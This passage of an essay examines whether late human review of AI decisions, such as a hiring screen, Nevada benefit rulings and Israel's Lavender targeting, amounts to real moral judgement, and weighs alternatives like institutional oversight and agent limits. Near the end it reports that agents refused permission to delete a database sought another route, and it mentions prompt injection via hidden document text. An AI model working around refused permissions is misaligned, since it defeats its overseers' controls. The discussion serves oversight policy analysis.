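A system can satisfy the tracking condition even when the reasons it tracks are bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The attack is unlawful, but the weapon satisfies the condition because it does what the commander wants. The hiring screen could likewise satisfy it by serving the personnel director's wish for staff who stay a year.

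*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on later work by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, which separates reasons close to an action, such as the intention to send a particular email, from more distant ones. A system can follow the close reasons perfectly and still fail to follow the distant ones. For instance, even if the screen finds people who will fill four posts for a year, it might defeat the chain's broader aim of treating applicants fairly.

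The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person in the design or use of the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that responsibility lies with the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The hiring screen could easily have the same problem. The vendor's engineers may know that it does badly with unusual careers but expect recruiters to allow for that, while the recruiters know that they answer for rejections but trust the score too much.

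Neither condition requires a late reviewer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view, held by some critics of autonomous weapons, that a person must approve each attack shortly before it happens. They draw a comparison with drunk driving, where a driver too drunk to avoid a crash may still be responsible for it because of an earlier decision to drink before driving. A personnel director who allows 20 seconds per application, knowing that nobody can read one in that time, is in a similar position, though the recruiter also has some responsibility. On this account, users of a system have a duty to check beforehand whether it will let them do what they ought to do, and its designers have a duty to make that check possible.

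### Control over a decision that nobody made

An organisation might satisfy both conditions without anyone having made the moral choice. *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) gives the example of a hiring tool that ranks applicants by how likely they are to be "high performers". The recruiter can override the ranking, the ranking follows the firm's stated aims, and people at the firm understand what the tool does. Yet perhaps nobody has asked what the firm should value in an employee, because a definition of merit came with the software and data.

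Walton, an independent researcher who also runs an AI company, calls the missing act *authorship*. It means exercising judgement about the terms of a decision and being answerable for that judgement. Walton names five junctures where people tend to skip it.

| Juncture | Question for the supermarket chain | How people may skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | Should the chain favour people who will stay a year? | The vendor's default aim becomes the chain's aim |
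| Standards | What makes a prediction good enough to justify a rejection? | The chain relies on the software's own confidence |
| Verification | Does the score fit this applicant? | The recruiter assumes that somebody has checked |
| Acceptance | Should this rejection go out? | It goes out at midnight unless somebody stops it |
| Final form | Who will answer for the rejection and its effects? | The recruiter signs but has no reasons to give |

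Someone has to settle the ends and standards once, often long before the recruiter arrives, but the other three junctures recur with each applicant.

Walton allows that judgement can come late. In a contrasting example, a physician uses software to draft the record of an appointment, then corrects the draft against what happened and signs it. She is a late reviewer too, but she saw the patient herself. The firm in the hiring example only bought its standard, whereas the physician's profession worked out the standards for a good record and she adopted them when she joined it.

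Authorship is a demanding requirement because Walton thinks somebody must actually have faced the choice of how to define merit and made it. It is not enough that a recruiter could defend the firm's definition if asked. A rejected applicant might reasonably care less about whether somebody deliberated two years ago than about whether anyone will listen to an objection now. Authorship is also hard for an outsider to verify, since a director can write a page about the chain's values after choosing the software, just as a recruiter can write a paragraph after clicking "confirm".

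### Does the reviewer only ratify?

These points suggest a general argument against relying on late review:

1. By the time the reviewer arrives, the system has already framed the question and the options.
2. The reviewer can only accept or reject the result.
3. A person who can only accept or reject a result on other people's terms makes no moral choice.
4. Somebody else made the moral choice earlier.
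5. Therefore, the review only ratifies that earlier choice.

The first premise is largely true of the hiring screen and even more clearly true of software that writes. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have an AI tool read the transcripts and evidence from unemployment benefit hearings, then recommend a ruling with its own analysis. A human referee would then sign or revise the ruling, starting from a finished argument for one answer. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

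But most decision-makers answer questions that someone else has framed. A jury must find a defendant guilty or not guilty under a law it did not write, yet few people think that jurors make no moral choice. Jurors differ from the recruiter mainly in having heard the evidence themselves, sometimes for weeks.

Whether the second premise is true depends on how an organisation designs the review. Colorado's reviewers must have the authority to modify a decision, and Nevada's referees could rewrite the ruling. The consequences of disagreeing also matter. If a Nevada referee revised a ruling, the department would investigate the discrepancy. Revising it is still a real option by the standards of Sterz and colleagues, but a referee with five minutes per case might seldom choose it.

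Taking the choice away altogether may also change how reviewers see their part in the result. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and less causally connected to a crash. If recruiters respond the same way, those who can only confirm rejections may stop seeing them as their own doing.

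The third premise is false. In a well-known philosophical example, a captain tells a man called Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the philosopher Frances Kamm's view that the captain, who created the dilemma, is responsible for the threat. Jim did not set the terms and has only terrible options, but he clearly faces a moral choice. In the same way, a recruiter can make a moral choice on terms set by the chain, while the chain remains responsible for those terms.

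Walton's account casts doubt on the fourth premise. If the chain took the one-year rule from the vendor's default settings, and the vendor never considered supermarkets, there may be no earlier moral choice to ratify. That makes an empty review worse, because the signature then makes it look as if somebody made a decision when nobody did. But it also gives a conscientious reviewer more to do, since a recruiter who asks whether it is fair to expect this applicant to stay a year may be the first person to consider the question.

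The argument therefore does not prove that late review can never involve moral judgement, although it describes many actual reviews well.

### Cases that no rule foresaw

A person at the end of the process may be able to provide what careful design cannot, an assessment of each case on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. Arguments for human judgement often assume that every case deserves this. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls it *individual justice* and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. The hiring screen cannot, because it generalises from past employees. With more data, it could compare the applicant with a smaller group of more similar people, but it would still judge the applicant by what other people did.

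Lawyers have traditionally relied on officials' discretion to supply moral judgement. According to *Proceduralizing Control and Discretion*, human discretion brings proportionality and common sense to legal decisions, prevents gross miscarriages of justice, and gives people the contact with another person that they need to feel heard.

The argument is especially strong in criminal justice. Sabera contends in *Beyond "Fairness"* that predictive tools such as the COMPAS risk score infringe a defendant's right to be treated as an individual, and that making them fairer or more accurate cannot fix this. If Sabera is right, a judge would have to set the prediction aside to protect that right, because relying on the score would infringe it even if the judge had checked that the score was correct.

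But individual justice can conflict with treating people alike, since not every recruiter will make the same exceptions. Some may make them mostly for people who remind them of themselves. In the European hiring experiment, nationality bias persisted even when the software had none, because of the professionals' own preferences. Sterz and colleagues suggest that someone overseeing software that assesses university applications might overrule a result and report the problem to the provider. If recruiters reported their exceptions, the chain could at least decide whether to make any of them a rule.

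Human judgement may also be worth saving for the cases that need it. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang proposes designing software to recognise *hard choices* and bring in a person when one arises. In a hard choice, the options are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang calls such options "on a par". Two job applicants might be on a par if one is fast and experienced and the other is patient with difficult customers. Chang thinks that someone who is merely uncertain which option is better may toss a coin, but that the options in a hard choice never by themselves make a coin toss permissible. Current software does not allow for hard choices, so a hiring screen might score one of these applicants half a point higher.

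Workshops in Germany give some support for concentrating reviewers' attention. In the workshops, described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as making sure that borderline answers received fair grades.

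In hiring, though, applicants with borderline scores are not necessarily the morally difficult cases. A score of 57 may only mean that the prediction is uncertain, while an applicant who scores 20 may have a strong claim to the job for reasons the software cannot represent.

### Petrov's decision

The most famous late reviewer is probably Stanislav Petrov, an officer in the Soviet air defence forces. In September 1983, an early-warning system reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Petrov's job was to alert the Soviet leadership if the data supported the report. He correctly concluded that the system had malfunctioned.

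Petrov had not designed the system, and he could do little except report the attack as real or as a false alarm. Whether the attack was real was a question of fact, but he could not be certain of the answer, so he had to decide which mistake to risk. If he dismissed a real attack, the Soviet leaders would lose time they needed to respond. If he confirmed a false one, they might start a nuclear war. Choosing between those risks was a moral decision, so his case shows that a veto can be a moral act even when it takes the form of a technical report.

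Leins and Kaspersen, writing for the Carnegie Council, nevertheless use Petrov's case to argue against relying on people in his position today. He had 30 minutes, he understood the limits of the machine's analysis, and he had the power to override it. Many current systems act in milliseconds, and Leins and Kaspersen doubt that the people watching them would have the same power. One successful veto also doesn't show how often other reviewers would do the same.

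### Other reasons to have a person there

A person at the end of the process can be useful without making a moral judgement. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that lawmakers might want a human in the loop to play, and note that not all are meant to make the system more accurate. The table applies these roles to the hiring screen and adds whether each requires the recruiter to judge the applicant's case.

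| Role | What the recruiter does | Does it require judging the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Corrects errors, bias and results that do not fit the person | Yes, except for simple errors |
| Resilience | Takes over if the screen breaks down | Only during the breakdown |
| Justificatory | Gives the applicant reasons | Yes, if the reasons are to be genuine |
| Dignitary | Shows respect for the applicant as a person | Disputed |
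| Accountability | Answers for the rejection | Yes, if the blame is to be fair |
| Stand-in | Shows that the chain has done something about worries over AI | No |
| Friction | Slows the process down | No |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job that software might have replaced | No |
| Interface | Links the system to the people who use it | No |

Making the process wait for a recruiter to confirm each batch can be valuable even if the recruiter is not thinking very hard. If a fault makes the screen suddenly reject everybody from one town, the delay gives somebody a chance to notice before thousands of emails go out.

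Justification requires more from the reviewer, because people want reasons to help them decide whether to accept or contest a decision. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, who found that people considered legal decisions less legitimate as AI became more involved in them. Adding a human might therefore make a decision seem more legitimate without making it better. A Nevada claimant whose referee signed the AI tool's analysis after five minutes would receive a full set of reasons, but they might not be the referee's own. Martin and Waldman also found that people cared far more about whether the data had been collected for that decision or compiled by a third party than about who decided.

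Arguments from dignity come in two versions. In the stronger version, a human's involvement shows respect in itself, because a decision by software reduces a person to their data. In the weaker version, respect depends on what the human does, such as considering the person's circumstances or letting them object. The weaker version is more convincing, because an applicant has little reason to feel more respected by a recruiter who rejects them without reading their application than by software that does the same.

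Many governments have nevertheless endorsed the general idea. *The right to human decision* describes it as the principle that a person with final authority should be able to review important decisions made by AI, and names the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those whose guidelines support it.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the US law professor Aziz Huq doubts that there should be such a right. He pointed out that no jurisdiction had defined it precisely. As The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* explains, he found each possible justification for it inadequate. He prefers a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. A score is well calibrated if its predictions match actual outcomes, so that of 100 applicants given a 70% chance of staying a year, about 70 stay.

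In *Automation Rights*, the law professor Orly Lobel (2024) is similarly puzzled that lawmakers most want a human involved where the stakes are highest, despite evidence that automation works well in fields such as healthcare and transport.

These objections are persuasive where a question has a right answer. A patient who may have a tumour should want the most accurate reading of the scan, whoever or whatever produces it. But good calibration cannot show that staying a year is a fair condition for getting a job. A perfectly calibrated screen could still reject the applicant who is going to care for a parent. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) makes a related reply to people who defend algorithms by pointing to human failings. It argues that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations that such comparisons leave out.

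Huq's doubts are harder to answer if the right guarantees only that a human takes part, because an applicant gains very little from a right to 20 seconds of a recruiter's time.

### Twenty seconds per target

The case for human judgement is strongest in life-and-death decisions, where an empty review also does the most harm. On 3 April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of an AI system called Lavender (Fortune, 2024). The journalist Yuval Abraham reported there that the Israeli army had used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination.

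The extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reports that early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why it had chosen a person or examine the intelligence behind the choice. One source said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to confirm the target was male. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the investigation put the system's error rate at 10%.

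The army gave a different account, saying that the system's output was only advisory and that humans made the key decisions. It said in a statement quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the relevant definitions in international law. The Conversation also reported that an Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye in 2023 that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

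*Expedient or Reckless* (2024), a legal analysis published by Opinio Juris, found the two accounts at least partly compatible and asked whether anyone properly analysed a target after the machine's initial assessment. Both accounts could be true, because the army's statement described what analysts were required to do and the anonymous sources described what some officers did.

If the sources are right, the review was not a moral judgement about the target. Checking that a target is male does not distinguish a fighter from any other man. If 10% of targets were mistakes, the check could catch only the women among them. An officer cannot work out in 20 seconds who else is in a building, or whether killing the target could justify killing them. Those who approved the lists and set the policy on civilian casualties had already made the main moral choices. By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's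 reasoning, responsibility traces back to the people who made those choices, though the officers who authorised the strikes may share it.

The review could have been a moral judgement, even though it came late, if analysts did examine each target independently, as the army says they must, and could remove a person from the list.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that such systems erode moral agency. An operator who works at the speed of the software, and sees people as entries it has already classified, becomes less able to treat killing them as a moral question. More time might not help much, because the operator would spend it looking at the target in the system's terms. That would be a serious problem for any defence of late review, since using the system would weaken the moral judgement that the reviewer is there to provide.

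The accounts of Lavender fit Schwarz's argument but are weak evidence for it. The officers were also at war, and their commanders had told them they could adopt the lists. Either fact might explain a 20-second review. Petrov's case shows that a person can work with a military warning system and still question it, but he had to judge one incident, while the officers had a list of thousands of names.

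### When a late review is a judgement

Nozick's test applies to the reviewer as well as the software. Suppose the recruiter confirms the rejection of the applicant with 57. Had the application contained a strong reason against rejection, would the recruiter have noticed it, considered it and been able to act on it? If so, confirming the rejection was a judgement too, but not if the rejection would have gone out whatever the application contained. The recruiter can pass this test while agreeing with the software, but must be capable of disagreeing for a moral reason.

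An auditor could partly check this. Besides planting the wrong scores described earlier, the auditor could plant applications that are scored accurately but low, for a reason the chain has promised not to hold against people, such as caring for a relative. A recruiter who repeatedly confirms these rejections without comment is probably not considering the reasons.

The check would show whether recruiters notice a moral question, but not whether they answer it well. Two conscientious recruiters might read about the dying parent and reach different decisions, perhaps because one is thinking of the applicant and the other of the colleagues who would have to cover the shifts after eight months. Each would have made a moral judgement and could explain it to the applicant.

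Even a recruiter who passes the test judges only one application at a time. Santoro's proposal to settle such questions in advance has an advantage here, because the personnel director can change the one-year rule for everyone. Acting alone, a recruiter who concludes that the rule is unfair to carers must either stop every carer's rejection, and so make policy without the authority to do so, or keep confirming rejections they believe are wrong.

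## What do the critics propose instead, and would it work better?

A recruiter who thinks the one-year rule is unfair to carers can let an applicant through but cannot change the rule. Most critics of human-in-the-loop requirements want to require more of the people who can change it, though they disagree about who those people are and how far to trust them.

### Prove it before adopting it

Green's 2022 survey of oversight policies proposes *institutional oversight*, which puts the burden on the public agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency could not use the algorithm in high-stakes decisions until it had justified its plan in writing and the public, or an elected body, had approved it.

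The agency would first explain why it should use an algorithm at all. Green would rule out some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the software became. For other uses, the human role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, transparent tests, the software could run mostly on its own, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless studies show that the algorithm helps them.

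The agency would then have to show that its reviewers can do the job. Researchers would first test the arrangement with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and use the results to improve it before testing the staff who would use it. After adoption, the agency would keep checking, for instance by comparing how often reviewers overrule the software for people of different races. Without such evidence, the assumption would be that human review does not work.

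For the approval stage, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the city council's permission to use surveillance technology. They must publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, which the council discusses at an open meeting before it decides. State and federal agencies could adapt "notice and comment", the procedure for making US regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and explains how the final version responds to them.

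A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows what Green's proposal might change. Police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Under the proposal, the force would have had to present test results before using the software, and the argument after the arrest would have focused on the people who adopted it.

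An agency that has already picked a product will not judge it neutrally. It could test reviewers on errors that are obvious or unusually frequent and still truthfully report that it ran an experiment. Outsiders can challenge such a report only if they have time and expertise. Trade associations and privacy campaigners sent comments when Colorado consulted on its hiring rules, but people whom a system might reject next year are much harder to organise. An independent tester whom the agency could not choose would address these problems better than a longer report.

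In 2022, Green found no policy that required agencies to test human review before adopting an algorithm. The EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, and describe how humans will oversee the system, before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. But they will not have to show that the oversight works or consult the public. Institutional oversight therefore has no record of success yet, and the case for it rests on the failures of untested review. Elected bodies do sometimes reject a technology, as the US cities that banned police facial recognition did, though campaigners had to overcome strong resistance from agencies.

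Approval also risks making a bad system look respectable. Green makes this objection to human reviewers, but a council vote would give the system far more respectability than a clerk's signature.

### The MABA-MABA trap

Testing can show that reviewers cannot cope with a system, and Crootof and colleagues want regulators to shape the system so that reviewers can do their job. They think lawmakers keep falling into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after the lists engineers have long made of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Machines are fast and consistent while people understand context, so a lawmaker who worries that a machine will miss the context adds a person. The lawmaker wrongly assumes that combining them will keep the strengths of both. The person may instead slow the machine down and bring in their own biases, while the machine works too fast for the person to consider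 the context.

Even a person who distrusts an automated system can make things worse. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The destroyer's new navigation system had proved unreliable, so the captain used it in manual mode. But manual mode removed several safeguards and let crew members transfer steering between stations without realising it. The display showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

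Crootof and colleagues find better models in three US industries. The railroad rules, which are the most specific, cover equipment that can stop a train automatically to prevent an accident. They require designers to keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time and to give adequate warning before the operator has to act. A display may use no more than seven colours, with urgent information in the centre. Companies must also write down their assumptions about human performance, so that somebody can later compare them with what happened. A similar rule for hiring would require the supermarket chain to state in writing its assumption that a recruiter can judge an application in 20 seconds.

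Nuclear regulators learned from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Staff let the water fall below the top of the reactor core after an instrument showed an open valve as closed, and no instrument showed whether the core was still covered. Certain applicants for a construction permit must now submit a control-room design that reflects "state-of-the-art human factor principles", and the regulator's guidelines on such designs run to 563 pages. The Food and Drug Administration prescribes less for medical devices, which people use in far more varied settings, and relies more on testing. Makers of some devices must show that the intended users can use them effectively, and the agency's guidance mentions settings with dim light, noise and moving vehicles.

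The approach also covers the pressures on the reviewer. Many US states require doctors to check an algorithm before prescribing controlled drugs such as opioids. The company that produces the risk scores insists that they do not replace a doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution. Helping that doctor would require changing what happens to doctors who disagree with the score, since a clearer display would not remove the risk.

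Crootof and colleagues caution that the comparison has limits. In all three industries, failures can injure or kill people, and expert agencies regulate heavily at great cost. Regulators would find it much harder to count unfair rejections, or to specify a display that protects an applicant's dignity, than to count train crashes. Crootof and colleagues also call the three regimes successful without giving accident figures that would show how much the rules on human factors contributed.

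They also used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example to avoid, because it divided duties between the provider and the organisation using the system and left nobody responsible for the combination. The final Act is better, since Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign competent, trained and supported people to oversee it. But the vendor still designs the recruiter's display while the chain sets the recruiter's workload, and no regulator has to license the display and workload together before the chain starts rejecting applicants.

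### Giving the reviewer a workable job

Some researchers accept late review and try to make it effective. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer the most detailed plan for this, a framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, not by whether a reviewer has signed a form.

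The framework requires overseers to be explicitly appointed, trained for the role, and matched to it by skill. A domain expert might judge individual outputs while a developer watches for technical faults. The interface should show the system's uncertainty and measures of the risks the overseer is there to catch, and warn when a measure goes out of bounds. The organisation must give overseers enough time, define who is responsible for what, and connect frontline reviewers with people who can change the system.

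Gaube and colleagues divide that work into at least three layers. In a hospital where AI checks brain scans for bleeding, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient. A system designer looks across many scans for signs that the AI is getting worse, and may retrain it. A compliance officer uses patient reports to insist on retraining if the hospital is failing its legal duties. At the supermarket chain, the recruiter would still handle the applicant with 57, but someone else would notice if the screen kept giving carers low scores, and would have the power to act on it.

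Reviewers themselves ask for similar things. In the German workshops on checking an AI system's grades, Faas and colleagues had participants design the interface they wanted. Participants asked for a clearly defined role, a view of how the AI reached its grades, a way to contribute something meaningful, and a chance to exchange views with other reviewers. Faas and colleagues did not measure whether such an interface would help anyone catch more mistakes.

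The evidence for the individual measures is uneven. Explanations barely improved clinicians' accuracy when an AI was biased, and having physicians judge heart sounds before seeing the AI's assessment did not protect them from its errors. The case for giving reviewers time and access to the underlying records is stronger, because reviewers who lack them, as at Cigna, cannot review the decision. Gaube and colleagues concede that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight, and that in some settings it may not be humanly possible.

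Johann Laux, who has written with them and with Baum, proposed in 2024 planning for reviewers who fail. Democracies guard against unwise officials by making them give reasons, limiting their terms and powers, having groups take decisions, and letting courts and the public examine the results. Laux calls this institutionalised distrust and applies it to the people who oversee AI. At the supermarket chain, two recruiters might decide doubtful cases together and rotate out of the job after a few months. They could stop a rejection but not alter the cut-off, and they would have to give reasons that an applicant could challenge.

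Using more than one reviewer removes some of the dependence on one tired person, but it multiplies the cost of a review that the chain already considers too expensive. Two recruiters who have seen the score of 57 may also both defer to it. The argument for these principles comes from democratic theory, not from trials with reviewers.

### Limits instead of approvals

A business that will pay for only seconds of human attention could stop asking for approval of most steps and use that attention elsewhere. Amazon's security staff are the most prominent advocates of this approach. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register in June 2026 that people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Brandwine compared them to nurses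 who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones.

Amazon's written position is less sweeping than that headline. Its cloud business, AWS, warns in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* that if every action needs approval, approval becomes "reflexive rather than deliberate" and liability shifts to people whom the arrangement has set up to fail. But AWS still says a person should decide before an agent moves money, changes valuable data or sends sensitive information outside the organization.

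For everything else, AWS relies on fixed limits, set outside the agent, on which tools it can use and which data it can reach. Instructions inside the agent are weaker, because an attacker can hide text in a document that tricks the agent into ignoring them. AWS's technical guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, sorts actions by risk. An agent may read files freely, needs one person's approval for minor changes, and faces stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If nobody answers in time, the system usually blocks the action. Standing permissions must be narrow, so the recruiter in Leeds could not tick "always allow" for every future email.

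Automatic checks look attractive when an agent takes many steps. At an AWS conference in December 2026, chief executive Matt Garman said that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops leaves about a 35% chance of success (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). The exact figure is nearer 37%, if errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task. If a reviewer catches 14% of the errors, the share of planted dangerous commands that people stopped in Anthropic's test, the chance of success rises only to 42%. If an automatic check catches 89%, as Anthropic's classifier did, the chance rises to 90%. These estimates ignore false alarms, and ordinary mistakes may be harder to spot than dangerous commands.

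Garman was launching AWS Greenlight, a product that blocks an agent's actions if they break rules the customer has set (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). Such a check can be completely reliable and still miss most of what matters in hiring. It can stop an agent from emailing applicants before a manager has approved the ranking, but it won't catch an agent that ranks an excellent applicant last, because that breaks no rule.

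Comparing results across many applicants covers part of that gap. A monthly comparison of pass rates might well show that applicants with long career breaks pass the hiring screen less often than others, a pattern no recruiter could see from the shortlist. The chain would need to record who had taken a break, and enough of them would have to apply. Even then, the comparison could improve the screen for later applicants without helping the carers already rejected.

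Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument. Garman said that a lack of trust stops customers from putting agents to work, so fewer approvals should mean more sales. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* mentions that the company also sells an AI recruiter that conducts voice interviews with no human in the loop. Still, experiments by people with no commercial stake also find that attention fades, which supports the claim about repeated approval.

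*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website in a single week early in 2026. The company responded by having senior engineers review more AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. Extra review of risky changes fits AWS's principles, but it also shows that Amazon still turned to human approval when its own sales were at stake.

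AWS would let an agent earn more freedom through records of what it recommended, what the human decided and what happened next. This plan still has two weaknesses. First, if people approve 97% of requests, as users of Claude Code do, their decisions will nearly always match the agent's recommendations, whether or not anyone was paying attention. Second, the plan then depends on the records of what happened next, which seldom exist for rejected applicants.

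The other weakness is that blame could fall on people who didn't set the agent's limits. Brandwine wants "accountability end to end", meaning that whoever deploys an agent answers for what it does, even without approving each step. That is fair to a manager who chose the limits, but it would put a recruiter who merely started an agent configured by the IT department in a new moral crumple zone. The limits can also fail, and Brandwine accepted that none of Amazon's controls is foolproof. He described agents that were refused permission to delete a database and looked for another way to achieve the same goal.

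### The hiring screen under each proposal

Critics complain that human review comes too late, leaves too much to the company's discretion, and is hard to enforce. The table shows how each of their proposals would apply to the supermarket chain.

| Proposal | What the chain would do | When people use judgement | Who sets the terms | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional oversight | Show that recruiters catch the screen's mistakes, then seek permission to use it | Before adoption | An outside body | That body, by refusing permission |
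| Regulating the whole system | Meet standards for the display, caseload and training | During design, and again in use | An expert regulator | The regulator, by withholding a licence |
| Effective review | Give trained recruiters time, records and a way to get the cut-off changed | Mostly after scoring | The chain | Nobody, unless a law adopts the requirements |
| Limits and monitoring | Block forbidden actions and compare pass rates every month | When setting limits, then after results arrive | The chain and the vendor | Software enforces the limits, but nobody outside checks them |

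The proposals in the first two rows would take discretion away from the supermarket chain, but neither exists for a private employer's hiring software. Green designed institutional oversight for governments, and a supermarket has no council to vote on its cut-off. Licensing would need a regulator with enough staff to write and apply the standards. Colorado budgeted little for its law, which suggests that legislatures may not pay for such a regulator.

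The main attraction of the measures in the last two rows is that the chain could adopt them next week, but it could drop them just as quickly. Still, monitoring is easier to enforce than good review, because a law can require a company to publish its pass rates, and an inspector can recalculate them from the records without guessing what a recruiter was thinking.

### Using the criticism to remove the reviewer

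Companies that want to stop paying for human review can use any argument that it fails. Other large companies are moving in the same direction as Amazon. In April 2026 a Google Cloud executive described a shift in cybersecurity from defence with a human in the loop to an "AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans", The Next Web reports. That may work well for blocking attacks, where speed matters and the aim is clear, but a vendor of hiring software could describe its product the same way.

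Green rejects removing people and letting algorithms run alone. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether a given decision should have a human in it, but they describe Michigan's fraud system, whose accusations were wrong far less often when a person had reviewed them. The error rate with human review was still terrible, and the two groups of cases may have differed. Even so, abolishing the reviewers because they performed badly would probably have made things much worse. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

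Before replacing its reviewers, a company could test them and the replacement on the same planted errors, as Anthropic did with its classifier, and publish both results. That would settle which works better for dangerous commands, but not for cases like the applicant with the dying parent. An automatic check has no rule for a reason that nobody anticipated, and comparing pass rates each month doesn't involve reading individual applications.

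AWS tells customers to be ready to bring human oversight back if evidence shows it is needed. This is difficult because reviewers lose their skills when they stop practising, and an employer that has let its experienced recruiters go may have nobody left who can do the job.
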